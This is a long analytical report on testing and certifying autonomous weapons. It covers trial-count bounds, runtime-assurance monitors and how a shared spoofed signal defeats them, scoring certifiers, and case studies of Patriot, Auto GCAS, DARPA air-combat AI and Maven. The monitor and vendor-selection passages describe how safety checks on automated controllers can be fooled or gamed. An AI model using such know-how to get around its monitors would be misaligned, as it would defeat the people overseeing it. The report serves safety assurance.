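It also depends on testing the conditions that the robot will meet. If 5% of its missions take place in fog and nobody has tested it there, its failure rate in fog could be anything. Even after 3,000 failure-free trials in good weather, the upper bound across all missions is about 5.1%, nearly all of it from the fog. Testing each condition separately solves the problem but takes more trials. Five tasks in four conditions make 20 combinations, which need 6,000 trials at 300 each. More tests also give more chances for a lucky pass. If the true failure rate were 1% in all 20 combinations,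 there would be a 63% chance of seeing no failures in at least one set of 300 trials.

Software updates also undermine the count, because trial results apply to the version tested. A team that runs 100 trials a day needs a month to reach 3,000. If the contractor releases an update every two weeks, the team never gets beyond 1,400 on any version, which supports a bound of about 0.2%. Older results still provide some evidence if engineers can show that an update did not change the relevant code, but retraining a neural network on a few new images may change how it labels old ones.

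Better records make that argument easier to check. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, Pentagon rules that took effect in September 2026 require teams to record which AI models and versions they used to write or test software. The rules also require a person to approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions. But agentic systems can change without any update, so Richard and colleagues want testers to measure the systems' behaviour again during service and reset the baseline.

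### Runtime assurance and growth curves

Runtime assurance avoids some of this testing by limiting what a complex controller can do. Engineers add a simple monitor and backup controller, both small enough to check thoroughly. The complex controller drives the robot while the monitor tracks the robot's position and speed. If the robot is about to break a fixed rule, the monitor switches control to the backup, which takes a safe, predictable action such as braking.

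The monitor has to act while there is still time. Suppose the robot must not leave a marked area. It drives at 5 metres per second, takes half a second to switch controllers, brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, and may be wrong about its position by 2 metres:

switching distance = 5 × 0.5 + 5² ÷ (2 × 2.5) + 2 = 9.5 metres

If the monitor takes over at least 9.5 metres from the boundary, the robot should stop inside it whatever the complex software commands. If it takes over much earlier, the backup will keep interrupting safe driving, and crews may look for a way to turn the monitor off.

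A certifier can replace one very demanding claim with two modest ones. If the complex software heads for the boundary in at most one mission in 100, and the monitor fails at most once in every 1,000 times it has to act, the robot should leave the area no more than once in 100,000 missions. Showing this directly would take about 300,000 missions without a failure, whereas showing the two parts separately takes about 300 missions and 3,000 tests of the monitor, with at least 90% confidence that both bounds hold.

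The multiplication is valid only if the software and the monitor fail for different reasons. If both rely on the same satellite signal, and an enemy falsifies that signal in one mission in 1,000, the robot may leave the area about once in 1,000 missions however good the monitor is. The monitor also needs a rule simple enough to check. It can enforce a boundary, a speed limit or a ban on firing towards a village, but no simple rule distinguishes a rifle from a shovel. A certifier can therefore use runtime assurance to support claims about where the robot will shoot, but must still rely on tests of the classifier for claims about whom it will shoot.

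Performance growth curves answer a different question, which is whether the system is improving fast enough. Testers plot failures against testing time and fit a curve. The Department of Defense suggests tracking major and minor failures, losses of control and incorrect decisions. A common model for equipment is:

total failures by time t = λ × t^β

Here λ sets the scale, and a β below 1 means failures are becoming rarer. Suppose the robot has lost control 20 times by hour 100 of testing and 40 times by hour 400. Those figures fit λ = 2 and β = 0.5. The overall average is one failure every 10 hours, but the current rate, which is the slope of the curve at hour 400, is one every 20 hours. On the same curve, reaching one failure every 100 hours would take a total of 10,000 hours of testing.

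A certifier can use the first of these figures to claim that today's robot is better than its average record. The last is a forecast, and it should lead the programme to consider a redesign, since few can spare 10,000 hours. The department warns that most such models do not account for changes in the environment. A curve can also make a system look better than it is if testers move to easier terrain, or if engineers fix only the faults that appear on the test course. A board should not approve a robot based on a forecast from its curve.

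### Scoring the certifier

A certifier's confidence can be checked in much the same way as a weather forecaster's. The certifier states a probability that each claim will hold in service, somebody records what happened, and the Brier score measures the difference. The American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed it in 1950:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the claim held and 0 if it did not. A perfect score is 0, and a certifier who gives 50% every time scores 0.25.

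Suppose three certifiers each assess the same ten claims, such as "units will report no more than ten wrong boxes in the first 200", and seven of the claims turn out to be true.

| Certifier | Stated probabilities | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% for all ten | 0.27 |
| B | 70% for all ten | 0.21 |
| C | 90% for seven, of which six held; 30% for three, of which one held | 0.15 |

Certifier A is overconfident and does slightly worse than someone who always says 50%. Certifier B has exactly the right average confidence but cannot tell strong claims from weak ones, so B's 70% would not help an official choose between two systems. Certifier C's confidence is a little off in both groups, but C is still the most useful of the three.

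Ten claims are too few to judge a certifier's calibration. Even 20 give only a rough check, because a well-calibrated certifier who is 90% confident in each claim would still see 15 or fewer hold about 4% of the time. A board that approves a handful of systems a year would do better to score the dozens of smaller claims within each assurance case, though claims about the same robot tend to fail together.

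200 uses are too few to establish whether a failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, so certifiers also need to make predictions that service records can settle, within the conditions of the approval. The Brier score penalises overconfidence too little when disasters are very rare. If a claim fails, a certifier who gave it 99% gets a penalty of 0.98 and one who gave it 99.9% gets 0.998, although the second put the chance of failure ten times lower. A logarithmic score separates them better, with penalties of 4.6 and 6.9.

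Refusals are harder to check because a refused system produces no results from service, so an overcautious certifier may never learn of the mistake. A programme can recover some of that information by continuing to test a sample of refused systems or by releasing them for limited use under close supervision. Without such results, the scores will reveal over-trust much more readily than under-trust.

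Defence organisations have scored other experts in this way. In 2014, David Mandel and Alan Barnes published an assessment of more than 1,500 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts. The analysts were good judges, though slightly underconfident. It is unclear whether any weapons programme scores its certifiers. The Pentagon's guidebook lists methods for measuring machines, operators and teams, but none for scoring the people who approve the system. The department does not discuss individual reviews, so a programme could be keeping such scores privately.

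### Pressure to approve and pressure to refuse

Even a certifier with accurate beliefs may make bad decisions if the penalties for wrong approvals and wrong refusals are lopsided. The rule for firing on a contact applies here too: if approving a bad system does four times as much harm as refusing a good one, a certifier should approve only when more than 80% sure that the system is good enough. But a certifier who would lose their career after a fatal accident, and suffer almost nothing for a refusal, may wait until 99% sure. The penalties differ because investigators can trace an accident to the person who approved the system, but can seldom trace a soldier's death to a robot that was never deployed.

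The Pentagon is now making it harder to refuse approval for weapons that defend against drones. A September 2026 memorandum by the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of use, and anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Legal reviews should take ten days. If an official does not answer within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's office. When tests indicate low or manageable risk, officials must issue interim or conditional approvals.

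Counting delay as a risk is sensible, because a base without defences is also in danger. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reports that the memorandum does not authorise breaches of the law or compromises on safety. But requiring a special explanation only from officials who refuse makes approval the easier choice. Requiring a stated probability with every approval or refusal would correct this imbalance and supply the data for a Brier score.

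Organisation-wide deadlines add to the pressure. The Pentagon wants its proposed Autonomous Warfare Command to reach initial capability by October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A Senate bill would give a similar command its own operational test authority (National Law Review, *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*). Testers inside the command would know its missions well and could work quickly, but they would report to a commander whose success depends on fielding the systems they test.

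Vendors can mislead a board without falsifying anything. Suppose a robot fails in 1% of trials, and its maker runs ten separate batches of 300. Each batch has about a 5% chance of having no failures, so the chance that at least one batch has none is about 40%. A board that sees only that batch will believe it has good evidence for a failure rate below 1%. The remedy is a contract that gives the government the data from every run, including those the vendor set aside as invalid. The White House memorandum orders agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. That helps keep the fielded version the same as the tested one, but a board still needs separate rights to the test data.

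Independent testers are the usual protection against a vendor's selective evidence, and the Pentagon has far fewer of them than it used to. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, roughly half its previous staff, and cut its contractor support. The official reason was that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

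The office probably did duplicate some work, since the armed services have their own operational testers. But the Government Accountability Office has since found it overstretched, and the proposed budget would cut operational testing further. This does not show that a dangerous weapon has been approved, and a board with too little independent evidence might just as well become more cautious.

The cuts matter particularly for autonomous weapons because, under Directive 3000.09, the director of the same office decides what data to collect after the first operational tests and which new operating states need separate testing. Every software update that changes how a weapon behaves can add to that work, and contractors are releasing updates faster.

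## Four case studies: Patriot, ground-collision avoidance, air-combat autonomy and Maven

The Patriot air-defence system, the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, DARPA's air-combat programme and the Maven targeting system all let software make part of a decision that can kill people. Investigators and researchers have studied Patriot for more than 20 years. Public information about Maven's role in the 2026 Iran war comes from press reports and company statements, so any judgement of that case is provisional.

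### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Army Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

#### Task and authority

The Patriot batteries were there to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the Defense Science Board (2005) task force that reviewed Patriot's performance, the batteries had no assigned role against aircraft. But they could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

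Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which it will not fire until an operator authorises the shot, and an automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space, according to *Patriot Wars* (2017) by John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air defence. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft, where misidentification is much more likely. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told units not to use the automatic mode.

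#### What users and certifiers believed

In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles, and their apparent success made the Army complacent about automation. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the dangers of automation in air defence and urged caution, without success. By 2003 the Army was training crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. In a post-war briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army conceded that Patriot officers had spent 12 years training mainly on ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to follow everything else in the sky had "atrophied".

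The people who approved Patriot had more reason to doubt it than its crews did. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reviewed two decades of work under MANPRINT, the Army's programme for designing systems around soldiers. A series of operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked. Upgrades did not fully fix the problem, and crews did not learn about it in training. The Army assumed operators would make up for the software's mistakes.

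#### What the interface showed

The crew that shot down the Tornado saw a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their system sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, to which a friendly aircraft should reply automatically with a code, and got no answer. According to the summary of the RAF's inquiry in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world. The RAF board thought the criteria should have matched the weapons Iraq was known to have.

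The crew also had a poor view of the wider airspace. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio, through a neighbouring battery.

In the F/A-18 case, the screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Radar interference had produced the track.

#### What was measured

Before the war, the Army's human-factors specialists mostly examined controls and displays and used questionnaires to collect opinions. Testers treated soldiers' performance as a support matter, separate from the system's performance. Nobody had measured how often a crew would catch a false classification.

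Patriot shot down two coalition aircraft during the war in about 41,000 sorties, or one per 20,500. That rate is low per sortie, but Iraq fired only nine ballistic missiles at areas that Patriot was defending, so those two aircraft accounted for 18% of the batteries' 11 engagements. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software development contributes to military accidents, puts the share at 25% by counting three incidents among 12 engagements. In the third, however, an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery.

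Testers would have needed about 61,500 sorties without a mistake to show in advance that Patriot would hit fewer than one friendly sortie in 20,500. Planners could have seen the danger more easily by comparing the number of friendly flights they expected with the number of enemy missiles.

#### What happened

Early on 23 March, the Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when its flight path met the computer's criteria. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, and its crew had no warning of it. The Patriot battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of reply that all coalition aircraft used. The Patriot crew fired, acting within their rules for self-defence.

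The RAF board concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The board says the crew had about a minute to decide, while Hawley says they had less than ten seconds. In a takeover test, a minute might leave time for a radio call, but ten seconds would not.

After this shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any further shot. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had the launchers put on standby, so that none could fire until someone made it ready. When the false missile track appeared, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. He either did not know or did not remember that the batteries would then fire by themselves. The first available launcher fired. The interceptor searched for a ballistic missile, found none and homed in on the F/A-18.

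#### What testing had missed

The misclassifications had appeared in tests, and IFF had worked badly in training exercises. The Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it properly. The tests had not established whether a crew with little time and a weak link to headquarters could recognise a false track. Testers could not have examined the standby rule, because commanders introduced it during the war.

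*Machine Failing* accepts that the false tracks that arose when Patriot radars worked close together were hard to predict, but argues that most of the identification problems were well known. It blames their persistence on a development process in which soldiers tried the system only after its basic design had become too expensive to change.

#### What changed

The Air Force, which had operational control of the batteries, barred them from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to get approval, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Coalition forces were lucky that Iraq fired no more missiles. Commanders had gone from trusting the system too much to barely using it, although its record against real missiles was excellent.

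An Army board found that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training. It also recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor in flight, a criticism Hawley considers hindsight. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it.

The Army then developed new software and a larger command post. During the operational test, mistaken engagements like those of 2003 were still too frequent. Hawley's team came under "enormous pressure" to support a conditional release and leave the problems for later. The Army's independent evaluator could hold the programme office to a plan for fixing equipment, but had no power to make the training commands fix their courses.

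By 2017 crews were practising incidents like those of 2003 and learning to question the system's classifications. But their training courses were not much longer than before, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events did not follow the script.

### The F-16's ground-collision avoidance system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, pulls a fighter out of a dive when it is about to hit the ground.

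#### Task and authority

Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, fixed on a target or unconscious from the force of a turn. Auto GCAS compares the aircraft's projected path with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts a crash, it takes control at the last moment, levels the wings, pulls up at five times the force of gravity and then hands control back. It resembles the runtime monitors that take over from complex software, but it takes over from a person. Pilots can switch the system off.

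#### What users and certifiers believed

Pilots resisted the system at first because they did not want to give up control and feared nuisance alerts, according to the Service to America Medals, a federal employee awards programme, in its profile of Mark Skoog, a NASA engineer who promoted the system. Their fear was reasonable, since a sudden pull-up can ruin an attack and earlier collision warnings had been prone to false alarms.

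The designers built that concern into the system. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes three design principles in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collision. Avoiding collision is the system's main purpose, but it comes last because pilots would soon switch off a system that endangered or annoyed them.

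#### What the interface showed

Two arrowheads on the pilot's head-up display move towards each other as the aircraft nears the ground, and meet when the ground-collision avoidance system is about to act. Test pilots told Lyons and colleagues that the arrowheads helped them predict what the system would do.

The researchers also saw a risk that a pilot who can see exactly how much margin remains might use it to fly lower and harder than before. The designers had assumed that pilots would fly just as they did without the system.

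#### What was measured

To define a nuisance, test pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their own comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had recovered earlier or later than they intended. Earlier designs had set the threshold by height above the ground, but the new one used time, since 500 feet means something very different in level flight and in a steep dive. The result was a "nuisance budget":

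nuisance budget = latest moment for a safe pull-up − earliest moment pilots find acceptable

Suppose that in a particular dive the hardest possible pull-up must begin at least 3 seconds before impact, and that pilots object if it begins more than 4.5 seconds before. The system then has to start its recovery within a 1.5-second window, despite any errors in its map or position.

Needless pull-ups matter so much because real emergencies are rare. If a fleet made 100,000 flights a year and the system pulled up needlessly on one in 1,000, pilots would experience 100 needless pull-ups a year, whereas the system has made roughly one rescue a year.

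Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base about their trust in the system. The pilots said that the lack of false alarms mattered most. They also valued the system's reliability in tests, the arrowheads and a manoeuvre that matched their own training. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014) had examined the system's long development to see how culture, organisation and the technology itself affected trust. These studies are better at explaining why pilots were willing to use the system than at showing whether their trust matched its performance.

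#### What happened

The Air Force began installing the ground-collision avoidance system in F-16s in September 2014, and within four months it had saved two pilots, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The first rescue changed many pilots' minds about the system. In the last two months of 2014, when installation had barely begun, two other F-16 pilots died in the kind of crash it prevents.

The highest published count appears to be in *Auto GCAS*, by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system. It credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Neither page is dated, and the difference may be one later rescue. The laboratory's older *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* counted 11 pilots and 10 aircraft, with the latest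 confirmed rescue in July 2020.

These counts are strong evidence that the system works but weaker evidence about whether pilots' trust in it is calibrated. They omit needless pull-ups, pilots who turned the system off, and pilots who took more risks because they had it.

#### What testing had missed

Test pilots know a system's limits unusually well and fly planned profiles, so their flights could not show whether pilots in ordinary squadrons would leave the system on, or whether they would start flying dangerously low because they expected it to protect them.

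The Air Force funded further research on this point. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study. Lyons, one of the researchers, hoped the work would identify factors that undermine "trust calibration", according to Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems*, which also describes a large survey of pilots' views. Trust studies rarely follow users into service, but the method suits this system because over-trust could take years of successful rescues to develop.

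#### What changed

The F-35 received Auto GCAS in 2019. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will fit it to Super Hornets and Growlers. Israel has signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars for a crash-avoidance system on its F-16s, according to Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*.

A related system, which also prevents collisions between aircraft, passed its flight tests in 2017 but had not reached squadrons when the Air Force laboratory described it some years later. The obstacle was the lack of a suitable data link between aircraft rather than pilots' distrust. The Pentagon expected the system to save eight pilots and 18 aircraft by 2040.

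### Air-combat autonomy

DARPA started its Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019 to develop AI that could fly a fighter in a dogfight and to find out how far pilots would trust it.

#### Task and authority

DARPA wanted the pilot to direct the wider battle while software handled the close manoeuvring. In the main flight tests, the software flew the X-62A, an F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft. Safety pilots on board could switch the software off at any time. The test team therefore authorised narrower autonomy than DARPA hoped for in combat.

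#### What users and certifiers believed

In August 2020 an AI agent from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. The agent had perfect information about its opponent's position, which no fighter has in combat. The X-62A carried safety pilots, which suggests that the test team did not take the simulator result as proof that the software was safe to fly.

#### What the interface showed

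University of Iowa researchers began by studying pilots' trust in AI aboard a two-seat jet trainer. The pilot in the back seat worked on a battle-management display while the aircraft manoeuvred, apparently under AI control. In the early flights, a safety pilot in the front seat carried out the software's commands by hand, so the team could study reactions to AI in a real aircraft before the AI was ready to fly one.

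It also limits what the early results can show. The back-seat pilot might have been calmer because another person was at the controls, or might have mistaken the safety pilot's smooth flying for the software's.

#### What was measured

The team compared how often the back-seat pilots looked outside to check on the aircraft with how long they spent on their battle-management task, and recorded their physiological responses.

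A pilot who stops looking outside probably trusts the software more. To measure whether that trust is calibrated, the researchers would also have to vary the software's reliability and check whether pilots looked outside more when it was less reliable.

#### What happened

AI agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022. In September 2023 the aircraft flew against a crewed F-16 in what DARPA called the first dogfights between an AI-controlled fighter and a human pilot. The two came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. DARPA announced in April 2024 that the safety pilots had not needed to switch off the AI during the dogfights, but it did not say which side had won.

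By then the programme had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In May 2024 the Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, flew in the aircraft as it manoeuvred under AI control. His flight showed that the Air Force's leaders were confident in the aircraft, but a certifier would learn little from one more flight.

#### What testing had missed

Even if none of the 21 flights had involved a dangerous error, the true rate of such errors could have been as high as about 13% per flight, at 95% confidence. The software changes weaken this evidence further.

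The safety pilots also knew they were testing an experimental system and watched it closely. A squadron pilot managing weapons alone in the aircraft would have less attention to spare for it.

#### What changed

The Air Force has since moved on to Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. The first two designs, by General Atomics and Anduril, flew in August and October 2025. In another trial that October, an F-22 pilot used a cockpit tablet to direct an MQ-20 drone.

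The 2025 and 2026 trials do not appear to have produced published scores for pilots' trust or workload. Announcements of the early flights concentrated on the aircraft and their software. The nearest recent evidence is Smith and Schnell's experiment in live air-combat manoeuvres, where a system for directing pilots' attention raised trust and lowered workload. But their participants supervised software in their own aircraft, whereas a pilot who directs a separate drone through a tablet cannot feel it turning and has to look down to find out what it is doing.

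### Maven in the 2026 Iran war

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to pick out objects in drone video. Palantir built the current system, which combines several kinds of intelligence to help people find and choose targets.

#### Task and authority

Maven supports a decision that, at least formally, belongs to a person. It reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time of the war. *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (The Next Web, June 2026) reports that the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision. His statement describes who has authority, but not how much that person checks.

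#### What users and certifiers believed

In 2024 Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps thought about 20 people using Maven could match the targeting work of a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. A unit that plans for so few people depends heavily on the software, regardless of how its members would answer a trust questionnaire. Certifiers' views of Maven's reliability before the Iran war are not public.

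#### What the interface showed

In February 2024 Bloomberg described a display that put yellow outlines around potential targets and blue ones around friendly forces and no-strike zones. A school could appear in blue only if somebody had recorded it as a school. If the record was out of date, a school with no blue outline would look the same as a site that somebody had checked and cleared.

#### What was measured

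Bloomberg also reported that soldiers in the corps identified tanks correctly 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven, whose accuracy fell below 30% in snow. Those figures are for an older version of Maven, and recognising a tank is a different task from determining what a building is used for.

According to the best-known figure from the Iran war, reported in Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That is one every 86 seconds, but it does not mean that each target got 86 seconds of review. Fourteen officers working round the clock could spend about 20 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, compared with the 20 seconds described by one officer in Gaza. To judge the checks, outsiders would need to know how many people reviewed the targets and when.

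#### What happened

The war began on 28 February 2026. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. The evidence that the school was hit and that Maven supported the wider campaign is much stronger than any evidence linking Maven to the strike.

Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* of September 2026. Amodei said in June that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. The Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry by 26 November.

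Palantir's denial and the allegation about intelligence could both be correct. Software that accurately displays an old record has worked as designed, although the display is poor if it hides the record's age.

#### What testing had missed

Until the inquiry publishes its findings, nobody outside it can say what the pre-war tests covered. A test of object recognition would not have exposed outdated intelligence. To check for that, testers would have to plant outdated records, such as one listing a barracks that has since become a school, and count how many reached approval. The test would have to run at wartime speed, because reviewers who have time to order new imagery in an exercise may not have it in a war.

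#### What changed

No official finding has been published on which to base a change. The Pentagon's April 2026 targeting doctrine, which would give people a smaller role in each decision, came out before the inquiry into the strike had reported.

### Where the failures lay

For each failure, it helps to ask whether it would still have happened if the operators had known exactly how reliable the software was.

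| Case | Operators' trust | Certifiers' trust | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | The Tornado's attackers had learned to trust the classification | The Army fielded a system with known misclassifications and assumed that crews would catch them | Faulty IFF, missing codes, weak communications, radar interference, a misunderstood order |
| Auto GCAS | Early under-trust; over-trust is possible but unproven | No clear failure | Pilots died while the retrofit was just beginning |
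| Air combat | Calibration still unmeasured | No known failure; safety pilots limited the risk | No known failure |
| Maven | Over-reliance, alleged | Unknown | Outdated intelligence and ignored warnings, both alleged |

Better-calibrated trust might have saved the Tornado. A Patriot crew who knew how often the system mistook aircraft for missiles, and how few anti-radiation missiles Iraq was likely to fire, would have had good reason to wait, though waiting would still have risked their own lives. The actual crew had learned their over-trust from the Army, so blaming them alone would not remove its cause.

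It would not have saved the F/A-18. The tactical director thought he was keeping the decision open and had not decided to trust the missile track. He was following a rule that commanders had introduced because they trusted the system less. The rule was unsafe because an order he understood as "prepare" would make the batteries fire.

The clearest failure by a certifier is the Army's assumption that crews could correct known errors. The designers of Auto GCAS were similarly unsure about their users, but they measured what pilots would accept and designed the system accordingly. They also had an easier problem, because terrain is mapped, does not move and is not disguised as something else, and a mistaken pull-up usually does far less harm than a mistaken missile launch. Weapons developers could therefore adopt their method much more readily than they could match their success rate.

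The allegations about Maven call for different remedies. Training officers to doubt the software would help if they approved a target they had the means to question. It would help little if the building's record was years old and every other source repeated it, and even less if a commander dismissed a warning.

Investigators of the Patriot shootdowns also disagreed about where the fault lay. The Army board recommended a reprimand for an individual, Hawley stressed training and the crew's role, and *Machine Failing* blamed the way the Pentagon buys software. They may all be partly right, and the Defense Science Board cautioned that there was often too little data to settle the exact causes. An inquiry into Minab that examined only the officer who approved the strike, or only Palantir's code, could miss the cause.

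## Sharing case studies across programmes

A board reviewing the armed robot can learn from Patriot even though the robot will never fire at an aircraft. The Army had assumed that Patriot crews would catch the software's known mistakes. After reading the case, the board can ask the robot's makers which mistakes they expect gunners to catch and whether anyone has measured how many gunners do. The board could not use the number of friendly aircraft Patriot hit per sortie to assess the robot.

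### What carries over from one programme to another

A failure pattern is a chain of causes, and it can recur wherever the same causes come together. A failure rate is much less portable because it also depends on how often the hazard arises:

failures per mission = how often the hazard arises × how often the machine then errs × how often the crew miss the error

Suppose a drone loses its target in 10% of the missions in which an enemy jams its radio link, and its crews miss half of those errors. Crews will then miss an error in 2.5% of all missions on a front where the enemy jams half of them, but in only 0.05% on a quiet border where the enemy jams one in 100. The rates differ by a factor of 50 even though the drone and the crews are the same. A second programme with similar equipment might reasonably borrow the drone's error rate under jamming and the share of errors that crews miss, but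 it has to find out how often its own missions will be jammed.

The purpose of the system also matters. *Trusting machine intelligence* (Mayer, 2023) divides military applications into data analysis, autonomous systems and decision support. The problems of calibrating trust, the consequences of getting it wrong and the possible remedies differ between these groups. For example, the designers of the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system measured how early pilots would tolerate an automatic pull-up. A team building a robot that brakes for its driver could copy that method, but it would not help a targeting cell whose software displays an outdated record of a building.

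Operators can use warnings from other units more safely than reports of success. A gunner who hears that another unit's cameras failed in dust can check the robot's boxes more carefully on a dusty day, which takes only a little more time. But hearing that another unit's robot was right 95% of the time may lead the gunner to trust a different machine without good reason.

### A case record, field by field

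Programmes can compare cases only if they write down the same things. The following record has 12 fields:

| Field | What to enter | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The job the system was doing | Good driving is no evidence of good targeting |
| Conditions | Light, weather, terrain, range, jamming, enemy action and crew workload | They can look for cases that resemble their own |
| Authority | Who could start, veto or stop each action, and until what moment | An error may be harmless with a working veto and fatal without one |
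| Software version | Versions and dates of the code, model and training data | An update can make old results irrelevant |
| Interface | What the screen showed, what it left out and when each alert appeared | A crew cannot act on a warning that never reached them |
| Trust | How often operators expected the machine to be right, before and after use | The gap between this and true reliability is the calibration gap |
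| Reliance | How many right and wrong outputs operators accepted and rejected | Raw counts let other programmes calculate whichever score they use |
| True reliability | Right outputs out of the total in each condition, and how investigators established the truth | Over-trust and justified trust look the same without it |
| Outcome | What happened to people, equipment and the mission | The same error can cost a minute or a life |
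| Near misses | Errors that a person or luck kept from doing harm, and the number of missions | Near misses are more common than accidents, so patterns appear sooner |
| Approval decision | Who approved or refused the system, for what uses, on what evidence and with what confidence | They can examine the certifier's judgement as well as the crew's |
| Later result | What happened in service, with a date for the next check | It is the only way to learn whether the decision was right |

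A vivid account can still leave most of these fields empty. An annex to *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a white paper by a European Defence Agency working group, describes a hypothetical drone operator attacking armoured personnel carriers. Jamming often cuts her video in the last moments of an attack, so her drone can steer itself into a target once she has confirmed it. She has used this mode in the field only twice before. The software cannot tell friendly vehicles from enemy ones, so she keeps it switched off while flying over her own troops.

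The carriers are moving fast and throwing up dust, which might confuse the software, but a colleague who attacked under manual control has just lost the link. The operator switches on the autonomous mode. The video cuts out several hundred metres from the target, and a second drone shows that the carrier has been knocked out.

The story covers the task, the conditions, the outcome and most of the authority field, since the operator has to confirm the mode and the target and cannot abort once the link has gone. It does not give the software version or the drone's hit rate in dust. One hit is compatible with a hit rate of 90% or 30%, so a reader cannot tell whether she judged the drone well or was lucky. The agency wrote the story partly for the public, who do not need those details, but it recognises the operator's problem and suggests showing her an estimate of the drone's chance of success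 in the conditions she faces. Somebody would first have to measure that chance in dust and record it.

Some fields in a case study are easy to fill in at the time but very hard to reconstruct later. The European Defence Agency advises developers to number the versions of their code, models and datasets from the first experiments, because gaps in that history become costly in later phases. Trust is also hard to reconstruct, because a gunner who has seen a robot fail can no longer say reliably what they expected of it beforehand.

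The record should include the number of opportunities for near misses as well as the near misses themselves, since ten in 50 missions call for a different response from ten in 5,000. It should also cover refusals and allow "unknown" as an entry. Marking a gap as unknown lets the next programme see what to measure and avoids the risk that someone will include a guess in an average.

### Pooling results from several programmes

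Suppose three programmes have each run 40 takeover tests, in which a crew must stop a malfunctioning machine. Their crews failed 2, 6 and 1 times. A new programme has run 20 tests without a failure. From those 20 tests alone, the new programme can conclude only that its failure rate is probably below 14%.

The three older programmes had nine failures in 120 tests, or 7.5%. The new programme can treat this as if it were earlier experience of its own, but give it the weight of only 40 tests because the machines are not identical:

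estimate = (own failures + weight × others' rate) ÷ (own tests + weight)

= (0 + 40 × 0.075) ÷ (20 + 40) = 5%

This is a simple form of Bayesian estimation, in which earlier evidence sets a starting belief and new evidence revises it. The upper limit also falls from 14% to about 10%.

The weight reflects a judgement about how similar the programmes are. A weight of 20 would give an estimate of 3.75%, and counting all 120 tests in full would give 6.4%. A board should therefore choose the weight before it sees the new results, so that nobody is tempted to pick one that gives the answer they want.

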